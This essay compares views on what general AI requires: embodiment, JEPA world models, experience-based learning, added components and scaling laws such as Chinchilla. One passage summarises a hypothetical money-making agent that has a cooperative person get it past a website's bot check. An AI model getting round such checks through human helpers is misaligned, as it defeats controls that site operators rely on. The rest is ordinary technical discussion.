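To be motivated, a system must rank some situations as better than others. A model that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the ranking must come from something outside the symbols. Some biological theories tie motivation to staying alive, as The Deep Dish did with its amoeba example. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex digital environment could provide an equally difficult one.

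Prediction, they argue, does not even need grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistical patterns.

Understanding causes requires interaction, because an agent has to act and observe what changes. But the environment can be digital, as long as it follows consistent rules. For example, a program that edits one line of code, runs a test and sees it fail has learned something about what that line does. It has no body, but it has made the kind of intervention that Constantin describes as necessary for causal reasoning.

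To learn from experience, a system needs a way to value outcomes and move towards better ones. Reinforcement learning has provided this in games such as chess and Go. Ma and Narayanan also count human ratings of a model's answers as outside feedback.

They imagine a language-model agent on a server that browses the internet, stores its memory in files and writes its own tools. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever earns most. When it needs help, for example to get past a website's bot check, a cooperative person carries out its instructions but contributes no ideas.

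This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence inherently requires a body, but it is less convincing as an account of general intelligence. The helper acts as the agent's body whenever it needs one, and one of the five definitions requires success "in a wide range of environments". If those environments include kitchens and building sites, the agent also needs physical intuition, which Ma and Narayanan say intelligence can do without. Definitions of AGI differ on the same question of how wide a range of tasks to include.

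Their standard for grounding is also easy to meet. If test results and human ratings count as grounding, developers already ground general-purpose models during training, so the need for grounding gives them little reason to abandon those models. But Ma and Narayanan concede much to the opposing view on efficiency. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems and allow that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

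### Four years of sight and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares quantities of data. In a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the figures from a recent interview. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. This gives

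text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model and the visual data a small child has taken in each amount to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

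The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of visual data usually contains less new information than a byte of text. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, equivalent to 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns almost nothing. If only half of what a child sees repeats what she has just seen, the remaining 58 terabytes is less than the lower estimate for text. Text is repetitive too, but much less so than video. LeCun's supporters can answer that repetition helps a learner, since a system can predict only what follows some pattern. That is a reasonable point about how to learn from video, but it means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

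Another difficulty is that people born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence, so intelligence doesn't require 100 terabytes of it. Blind people still touch objects, hear and move about, so their case doesn't refute the claim that intelligence needs contact with the world.

LeCun's conclusion also concerns training on text alone, whereas developers train leading models on images too, and on the results of the models' own trials. If developers thought a model needed more data about the physical world, they could add video. To show that adding video would not be enough, LeCun needs a further argument about how existing models learn from it.

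His two totals are also nearly equal, so the amount of data cannot explain why a child and a language model have such different abilities. The difference may come from the kind of data, from what the child was born with, or both.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers mastered chess and algebra long before they could reliably pick up a cup. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Machines can easily do much of what adults find hard, but have difficulty with what a toddler finds easy. Tan and Jaiswal give a more recent example. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, which many people could not pass, while billions of people get food, find shelter and move around every day without thinking of it as an achievement.

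Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do this. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and notice the effort. Someone who picks up a wet glass has to judge its shape and weight, choose how hard to grip, and correct the grip within a fraction of a second if the glass slips. She is aware of hardly any of this and could not write it down, so although the internet contains millions of pages about algebra, it has very little about how hard to squeeze a glass.

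The paradox helps explain why physical skills have taken so long to develop, and it supports the claim that learning from experience is efficient, but it doesn't show that physical skills require a new kind of system. Ma and Narayanan cite work in which AI systems learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual input alone, although they think learning this way is extremely inefficient. General-purpose models now also control robots, as the November 2026 rankings show.

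### Predicting a description of the future

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. Like a language model, a JEPA learns by prediction, but it predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of the exact words or pixels. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, explains LeCun's reasoning with the example of a glass falling off a table. Someone imagining this expects the glass to break but does not try to predict where each splinter will land.

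A small example makes the method easier to follow. Bai (2026), in *LeMario*, describes building a JEPA for the video game Super Mario Bros. An encoder E turns each picture x into a list of 192 numbers, z, called a representation. A predictor P then uses the representation and the player's action a to estimate the next representation:

z(t) = E(x(t))

ẑ(t+1) = P(z(t), a(t))

In a simple form, training adjusts both networks to reduce

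‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λR

The left-hand term measures how far the predicted representation is from the one the encoder produces when the next picture arrives. With this term alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by turning every picture into the same 192 numbers, a useless solution that researchers call collapse. The term R prevents collapse by penalising representations that do not vary enough from one picture to another, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

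Predicting pixels is difficult when the future is uncertain. Suppose a falling leaf is equally likely to drift left or right, and one pixel will be 1 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right. A system trained to minimise average squared error will predict 0.5 for that pixel, and its full prediction will show two faint leaves, which will never occur. A JEPA can avoid this because its encoder can leave the leaf out. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at a time, so the case against predicting pixels is now mostly that it wastes effort on details that don't matter.

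An encoder might also leave out something that matters, such as a nail on the road. Randall Balestriero, who has developed JEPA models with LeCun, told 蒋's source that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

Danijar Hafner, who led DeepMind's Dreamer 4, doubts that a system should compress the world so heavily. Dreamer 4 learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved its decisions by trying out actions inside that model. It can mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a newly generated world each time. It is trained to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so it is closer to JEPA than the argument about pixels implies. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a more direct competitor to JEPA. It generates images, video and 3D scenes, and the company expects it to keep improving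 with more training computation.

### Planning with a JEPA

A system can use a JEPA to plan without a reward or a demonstration of the task. Someone gives it a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns the picture into a representation z(goal). The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead after H steps, and picks the sequence that minimises

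‖ẑ(t+H) − z(goal)‖

The system carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. If the cup slips, the next picture shows this and the system plans from there. A robot controlled this way therefore has at least a simple form of physical-world agency.

Meta released the fullest public demonstration of this approach, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of the frames and having it predict representations of what was missing. Meta then used fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes account of actions. This version was tested on robot arms in laboratories that had not contributed to the training data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

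The small amount of robot data V-JEPA 2 needed is good evidence that a system can learn much of what it needs for simple manipulation by watching video. But for these longer tasks, Meta's researchers gave the robot a series of intermediate pictures to reach one after another, so people supplied part of the plan. 蒋 adds that V-JEPA 2's results do not clearly show that its representations are rich enough for reasoning and planning in an open environment.

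Bai had the same problem on a much smaller scale. His model predicted the game well five frames ahead and could steer Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby targets. When he moved the target further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first large obstacle. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game without learning how to make progress through it. This was one person's project with a small model, but the difficulty is general, because a player may have to move away from a target to get around a wall. A planner that always chooses moves to make the screen look more like the target picture will not do that.

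In 2022, LeCun proposed stacking several JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Someone travelling from Paris to New York would plan at the top level to get to the airport and catch a plane, and leave the steps to lower levels. This is a fair sketch of strategic abstraction, but it is harder to see what picture would represent a successful product launch or a customer who stays loyal. A JEPA could in principle use other kinds of data, but success with robot arms and video games is little evidence that it would form the right concepts for a market.

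### Disputes about the term "world model"

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people have a small-scale model of reality in their heads, which lets them try out actions before taking them. AI researchers now use the term "world model" for very different things. 蒋 describes World Labs' Marble as essentially a 3D video generator and DeepMind's Genie 3 as a game simulator, although each company calls its product a world model. Under a stricter definition, a world model has to be built into the agent that plans with it.

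Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI systems lack, including metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and does not know. She says nobody knows what a world model ought to represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce flexible intelligence. She does think that compressed models a system can use for simulation would bring real improvements.

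A 2024 study found evidence of the kind of weakness that world models are supposed to fix. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave plausible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had learned what directions look like without learning a usable map. However, this model was trained only on directions, and supporters of scaling reply with a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

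LeCun regards a world model as only one essential part of an intelligent system. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, points out that people also model other people's thoughts and switch between several models depending on the task. Anyone planning against a competitor has to do both. Tenenbaum doubts that making world models larger would reproduce these abilities.

These comments weaken the case for starting from scratch. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, find that language models that also handle images tend to overlook physical constraints, while world models struggle with open-ended reasoning and with dividing a task into steps. They recommend combining the two. If they are right, a JEPA might be the component that existing systems need.

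### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, care less about whether experience is physical than about who produces it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have already learned much of what human data can teach them. To go further, they say, agents should generate their own data over months or years and be rewarded according to the results of their actions. For example, a person who rates cake recipes by reading them can reward only those that look good, while someone who bakes and tastes the cakes may discover that a strange recipe works.

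Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by itself. A proof checker tested whether each attempt was valid, so AlphaProof could learn from proofs that nobody had written. It had no body, and its environment was entirely mathematical.

Silver and Sutton therefore support the claim that an AI needs contact with a world outside its training text, but not the claim that it needs a body. Developers already train existing language models through experience when they reward code that passes its tests. Like Voss and Jovanović, Silver and Sutton want learning to continue throughout an agent's life, but that might not require a different architecture either.

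Experience is also much harder to collect for strategy than for mathematics. A proof checker returns a result almost at once, and a system can make millions of attempts. A company that enters a new market may wait two years to find out whether the move was wise, and it can't go back and try the alternative.

### Einstein's lift

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, connects physical experience with scientific creativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule, and induction is finding a rule in many examples. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising, as when someone sees a wet street on a dry morning and guesses that a pipe has burst. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for the abduction that produces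 new scientific principles.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory fitted the measurements very well. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box, like a lift, accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. To the physicist this is like gravity, and Einstein concluded that gravity and the effect of acceleration were the same phenomenon. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions.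 He thinks it might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it could not have found the principle itself, because Einstein did so by simulating a physical sensation.

Zahavy proposes an interactive world model in which an AI could run such experiments, for instance by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens. The system has to be able to intervene, so watching videos of lifts would not be enough.

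The historical case is a good objection to the idea that all discovery amounts to finding patterns in data, but it is weaker as proof of what language models cannot do. Zahavy divides Einstein's achievement into imagining the observation and explaining it, and says that the ARC-AGI benchmarks already test the ability to explain from very few examples. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models have become good at something like this. It is less clear whether they can imagine the right scene. Einstein had never been in a box in outer space, but he combined a familiar sensation with what he knew of physics. Books contain many descriptions of a similar sensation, how it feels when a lift starts to move. One test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and see whether it ever proposed the equivalence principle, although there may be too little text from that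 period to train a strong model.

Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He says that in mathematics the simulation might take place in an abstract landscape, so even on his account some creative leaps may not need physical experience. Very few people have ever made a leap like Einstein's, so a system could match capable humans at nearly all tasks, and count as AGI, without being able to invent general relativity.

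### What AMI Labs has shown

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding. This funding shows that investors take his approach seriously, but the public evidence for it is mostly research papers.

In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Meta owns V-JEPA 2, which is still the best-known demonstration of the approach.

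According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), a study that LeCun and Balestriero posted on 29 October found that a small model with the right data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the claim that systems can learn efficiently from the right kind of experience. It is not yet evidence that the small model can do more with its picture, and Bai's Mario showed that the ability to predict can differ greatly from the ability to act. A stronger test would give a JEPA and a general-purpose model the same robot and the same unfamiliar kitchen, then compare how much each manages to do and how much training it needed.

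## The view that added components can complete an existing system

A JEPA could work alongside a language model rather than replace it. The language model would decide what a robot should fetch, and the JEPA would work out how to move the arm. People who expect added components to be enough think general intelligence will come from combinations like this. In their view, no single part has to supply physical-world agency or strategic abstraction, because the combination may do what none of its parts can do alone.

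### Intelligence as a division of labour

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) points out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations whose members know different things. No single person, for example, knows how to build an airliner. A chemist and an accountant at the same firm can train and work in parallel because their subjects have little to do with each other. Drexler sees little benefit in merging such work into one opaque system, which would have to reproduce the same division of labour internally, where nobody could inspect it.

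His alternative is a collection of AI services broad enough to count as general intelligence, which includes the service of developing new services. He pictures tasks as points in a space of many dimensions, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering part of that space. To match a task to a service, a system could turn a description of the task into a vector q and a description of each service into a vector k, then choose the service with the highest value of

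cos(q, k) = q · k / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A request to translate a lease would be close to a service for legal translation. A request to value a second-hand fishing boat might not be close to any existing service. A service that builds other services could then collect records of past sales and train a new model. This would be slow and expensive the first time but cheap afterwards.

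This is a good answer to the objection that narrow parts only add up to a longer list of narrow skills, because the collection can extend itself. But Drexler counts long-term planning among the services, and expects high-level services to work by delegating to narrower ones. Something still has to break "enter the Brazilian market" into tasks that narrower services can do, and that is most of strategic abstraction. Drexler shows that a general intelligence need not be a single agent, but not how to build the coordinator that would break down such goals.

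One large language model can now translate, summarise and write code, so there is less need for a separate specialist in each than when Drexler wrote in 2019. However, a broad model is also a much better candidate for the coordinator than anything available then. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers focus too much on individual models, and that advanced capabilities can emerge when simpler agents interact with their environment and each other. If so, testing a model by itself may greatly underestimate what a system built around it can do.

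### Dividing agency into parts

One can divide agency into four parts. An agent has goals. It has implementation capacity, meaning some way of carrying out actions. It has situational awareness, or knowledge of the circumstances it is acting in, and it has planning capacity. One person usually supplies all four, but people also get them from different places. The executor of a will pursues the goals of someone who has died. A route planner on a phone supplies planning capacity and has no wish to go anywhere. It works like a function:

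plan = P(situation, goal)

The product launch described earlier could be divided in the same way. A written document would hold the goal, while web searches and sales records would supply situational awareness. A general-purpose model would do the planning. Email, a payment system and human staff would provide implementation capacity. If a competitor cut its price, a monitoring program would report this and the model would revise the plan.

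A written goal also helps an agent cope with changing concepts, which Constantin thought it had to do. The goal tied to a table of subscribers failed once the firm sold through shops. A written goal such as "keep our customers", with the reason for it and an instruction to ask the management in doubtful cases, can still apply after that change. This only works if the model has a usable concept of a customer, but the developer no longer has to write a conversion for every new table.

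Dividing the work between components is harder than the human examples suggest. An executor and a lawyer are both generally intelligent, so they can notice and repair a misunderstanding between them. But a monitoring program that tracks prices will not pass on a rumour about a new regulation, and the planner then cannot allow for it. Much of situational awareness consists of knowing which facts matter, which depends on the plan, so each component needs some of the knowledge in the others.

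### Memory, actions and a decision cycle

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed design for such a system. It begins with older systems such as Soar, developed in the 1980s. Soar acted by matching rules against the contents of its memory. A rule for a thermostat, for example, might turn on the furnace whenever the room is cold and the furnace is off. Such systems worked only where people could describe the world in logical statements and write many rules in advance. A language model can respond to almost any text without such rules, so it could supply the flexibility the older designs lacked.

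In the design of Sumers and colleagues, working memory holds the information needed for the current decision. Episodic memory records past events, semantic memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores how to do things, partly in the model's parameters and partly in program code. In each cycle, the system retrieves memories, proposes actions, evaluates them, carries one out and observes the result. The action may be external, such as sending an email, or internal, such as saving a lesson for later.

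Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, shows how such a system can extend itself. It writes new skills as pieces of code, tries them in the game and keeps the ones that work. Its skill for fighting a zombie can call on its skill for making a stone sword. Voyager therefore gains abilities without changing the language model's parameters.

This partly answers the argument that a memory store cannot do what the bookkeeper did when she learned that one supplier's "refunds" were really discounts. A language agent could reason about the same invoices, write the general lesson into semantic memory and retrieve it when reading other accounts. But if another supplier calls the same thing a "credit", the search may miss the lesson. The bookkeeper doesn't have to search, because she now reads every account differently.

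Smart and Clowes (2026), in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*, go further and treat outside resources as part of the intelligence. They draw on the philosophical theory of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook can be part of someone's thinking if she uses it in the right way. Language models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive tokens instead of letters. But a model can write three lines of code that count the letters, have another program run them and read the answer. A model that cannot process images can call a vision system. On this view, an AGI could specialize in assembling whatever mechanism a task requires.

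A model that writes code can also connect parts itself, whereas the chess engine that played from pictures needed a programmer to do this. Smart and Clowes add that a model with enough knowledge of a programming language can in principle do anything a conventional computer can. That is true, but the model still has to find the right program, and nobody has written a program that reliably decides whether a firm should enter a market.

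### Two ways to join a part

A developer can connect a component to a model by having them exchange messages or by training the two together. Tools and memory stores usually exchange messages, most often in text, without either side changing the other's internal workings.

Messages between components lose detail. Suppose a separate program generates the caption "a mug on a shelf" from a photograph and sends it to the model. If a robot has to pick up the mug, the direction of the handle matters, but no later step can recover it from the caption. The program generated the caption before anyone knew which details would be important. The model can send a narrower query, as in Smart and Clowes's example of repeated calls to a vision system, but it will not send one about a crack in the mug unless something suggests that there might be one.

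The same difficulty affects other added components. In *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025) want to combine language models with knowledge bases, reasoning systems and robot bodies. They describe connecting knowledge bases to large neural networks as an unsolved bottleneck, because the two represent and update information differently.

Shared training avoids the written message. An image encoder E turns a picture x into a set of features, and a small network called an adapter, A, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words:

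h = A(E(x))

The model then processes h together with the user's text. It can use details that a caption would omit, if the encoder kept them. Vision-language-action models use the same principle and also output robot movements.

The cost is that training on pictures may disturb what the model can already do. Write g(pictures) for the gradient of the loss on pictures, which is the direction in parameter space that increases this loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small distance η in the opposite direction. The loss on text then changes by approximately

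−η × g(text) · g(pictures)

If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, their dot product is positive and the model improves at both text and pictures. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the product is negative and the model gets worse at text as it gets better at pictures. Many such steps can produce the catastrophic forgetting that Voss and Jovanović described.

Developers can protect existing skills by freezing the language model and training only the adapter, though this limits the model to the concepts it already has. They can also mix text into the new training. Sumers and colleagues note that close integration also makes a system harder to update. A developer can replace a captioning program in an afternoon, but replacing an encoder may require retraining much of the system.

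The claim that no added component would supply the missing abilities is most plausible for components that only exchange messages with a model, because they cannot change the model's internal concepts. Training a component and the model together can change those concepts, but then it is hard to say whether the developer has added a component or trained a better model.

### A theorem in favour of many agents

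In Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conflict between tasks becomes a general argument against relying on one model. A single model has to minimise its average loss over all its tasks, so its parameters settle on a compromise. Let θₖ be the best parameters for task k, αₖ the task's share of the total, and θ the compromise. The compromise adds a loss of about

½ Σ αₖ ‖θ − θₖ‖²

where the distance counts for more in directions in which the task's loss rises steeply. A system with a specialist agent for each task would not have this loss.

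They also compare how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, increases. Leaving out constants, they put the error of a single model at N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions in the input. For K specialists whose hardest task has only d dimensions, the error is K × N^(−1/d). To reach an error of 0.1, a single model with D = 10 would need 10¹⁰, or ten billion, examples, while five specialists with d = 3 would need (5 / 0.1)³, or 125,000.

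From this, they derive a theorem that the error of a well-designed system of agents falls "exponentially faster" than a single model's as data or parameters increase. The wording is a little misleading, since both errors are powers of N. The number of examples needed does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The tasks must separate cleanly and use almost unrelated features. Each task's loss must be bowl-shaped near its best parameters, and the system must almost always send a task to the right specialist. The result depends most on the assumption that the single model must learn across all D dimensions. But real photographs and sentences fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, as Liao and colleagues themselves assume, and a large network may be able to exploit this as well as a specialist can.

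The assumption that tasks are unrelated also fits language models poorly. Much of their usefulness comes from overlap between tasks, as when practice in Spanish helps with Italian. Liao and colleagues account for overlap in an appendix, where the advantage of separate agents shrinks as the overlap grows and disappears when the tasks overlap completely.

A single model can contain specialists too. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many small networks, and developers train the router and networks together. Drexler cites a translation system of this kind in which the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of text without anyone assigning those roles. Liao and colleagues agree that such models correspond to the simplest case of their theory. The theorem is therefore a reasonable argument for specialisation, but it gives little reason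 to prefer separately built parts to a larger model with specialists inside it.

### Errors that multiply

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems often fail because of bad design, miscommunication between agents and the difficulty of checking their work. They blame the way people arrange the agents, but even in a good arrangement, errors build up when each step relies on the one before.

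Suppose a task takes ten steps and each step succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a checker that catches half of all failures and lets the system retry those steps once. A step succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the checker notices and the retry works:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.974

The chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.974¹⁰, or about 77%. The checker makes a much larger difference on longer tasks:

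| | Each step succeeds | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Half of failures caught | 97.4% | 77% | 7% |
| All failures caught | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

A perfect checker would let a system that almost never finished the 100-step task finish it more than three-quarters of the time, without any change to the model. This is probably the clearest reason to think that an added component can give a system an ability it lacked. Liao and colleagues recommend such checks after long chains of steps and before critical decisions, where several agents might also vote.

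The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. That is reasonable for a mistyped number. But if a step failed because the model's concept of a customer is wrong, a retry will probably fail too, and a checker built from the same model may miss the error. Some errors are also hard to catch in time. A failed software test can be detected immediately, but a company that sets the wrong price may not find out for months, after it has based many other decisions on that price. A robot that drops a glass may be unable to try again, even if it detects the error immediately.

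### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to hand-built parts comes from Richard Sutton, who later joined Silver in calling for AI systems that learn from experience. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers build their own knowledge into a system because it helps in the short term, when available computation is roughly fixed. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are far too complex to build in, so developers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity.

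The short history of language agents gives him some support. Researchers had to combine GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with reinforcement learning before it could choose actions in text games, whereas later models needed only suitable instructions. Models that take in images directly are increasingly used instead of separate captioning programs. Sumers and colleagues imagine this trend leading to a model that keeps its entire memory in a very long input, or that compares possible actions inside its own network without writing anything down. They thought this unlikely in the near future, but they advise developers to write code sparingly and only for generic algorithms such as tree search.

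Tools and memory have lasted better. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a simple form of memory, since it preserves the model's earlier reasoning. Such parts are likely to remain, because a model cannot have learned in training about a payment that a customer made this morning, and it cannot refund the payment without a connection to the bank. A calculator multiplies two twelve-digit numbers exactly and with very little computation, so there is little point in using billions of parameters to do it. Smart and Clowes suggest that larger models may also become better at using outside resources, so scaling would make tools more valuable. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

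Sutton's objection applies to components that handle perception or judgement for the model, which models have tended to learn to do themselves. It hardly applies to a calculator or a customer database, because neither contains a theory of how to think. A model cannot replace a robot arm, so a system that acts in the physical world will need added hardware whatever controls it. Strategic abstraction, however, is mostly judgement. A memory store and a good checker could help a model that plans well for a week to keep going for a year, but they would do much less for a model that cannot tell when its plan has stopped making sense.

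## The view that scaling an existing system is enough

Supporters of scaling can accept that no added part would give a model good judgement, because they expect judgement to come from more of the training that models already receive. Much of their confidence goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but its design was very similar, and OpenAI again trained it only to predict the next token. GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to learn this way.

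### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (gwern, 2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, researchers need only a design that they can apply fairly uniformly and make larger. If they then train bigger networks on more varied data, sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks at once, so nobody has to design a planner. On the weak version, which gwern attributed to DeepMind, AGI needs several modules that resemble parts of a mammal's brain, and researchers must invent each module before they can scale it. The weak version is close to the view that developers can complete a system by adding components.

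Gwern explained why learning to predict text might lead to reasoning by tracing how a system's prediction error falls as it learns. A system that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. Once the system has learned which words tend to occur together and a little about how sentences work, it needs about 2 bits. People need about 0.7 bits.

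The remaining errors are rare but important. If one model always uses "he" and "she" correctly and another picks between them at random, their average errors differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because few characters depend on the choice. The average also barely changes if a model writes that ice cream melts in a freezer, or that a character who died earlier in a story is still alive. Gwern concluded that the last bits of error are the "deepest", since a system can remove them only by working out what is happening in the text.

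He also worried that training might require more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He became more confident as models grew, and in May 2022 he wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a broader version of this view, which he first wrote down in 2017 and described in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new methods matter much less than the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that continues to reward improvement, and keeping the calculations numerically stable.

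Ilya Sutskever, whom gwern had named as one of OpenAI's believers in scaling, later became more doubtful. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

### Four things to scale

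Amodei and Sutskever may disagree partly because "scaling" can mean several things. Developers can do more pretraining (the text-prediction stage) or more reinforcement learning. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each problem, or run more copies of it.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so tracking pretraining alone could have missed most of its recent progress.

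Amodei says that reinforcement learning improves models as steadily as pretraining did. On tasks such as mathematics contests, scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of training, C:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

If b is 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 60% takes ten times as much training, and going from 60% to 70% takes another tenfold increase, to 100 times the original amount.

Letting a system compute for longer when it is used has been less impressive. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) includes among its evidence that this kind of scaling "wasn't as big as believed".

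The value of extra copies depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%. A proof checker can find the one correct proof among hundreds of failures, but nobody has a comparable checker for business plans. It is therefore not surprising that the most striking result came from mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Credit is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (Willison, 2026).

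The claim that scaling will produce missing abilities inside the model depends mainly on pretraining and reinforcement learning, because only these change what the model has learned.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known formula for pretraining comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. It is called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

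L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty −log p per token, using natural logarithms. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

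Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked them for the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The constants fitted these points badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the error. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

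The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or about 20 per parameter. The table gives the predicted loss for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which would take about a hundred times as much computation to train.

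| Case | E | Limited model | Limited text | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, corrected constants | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
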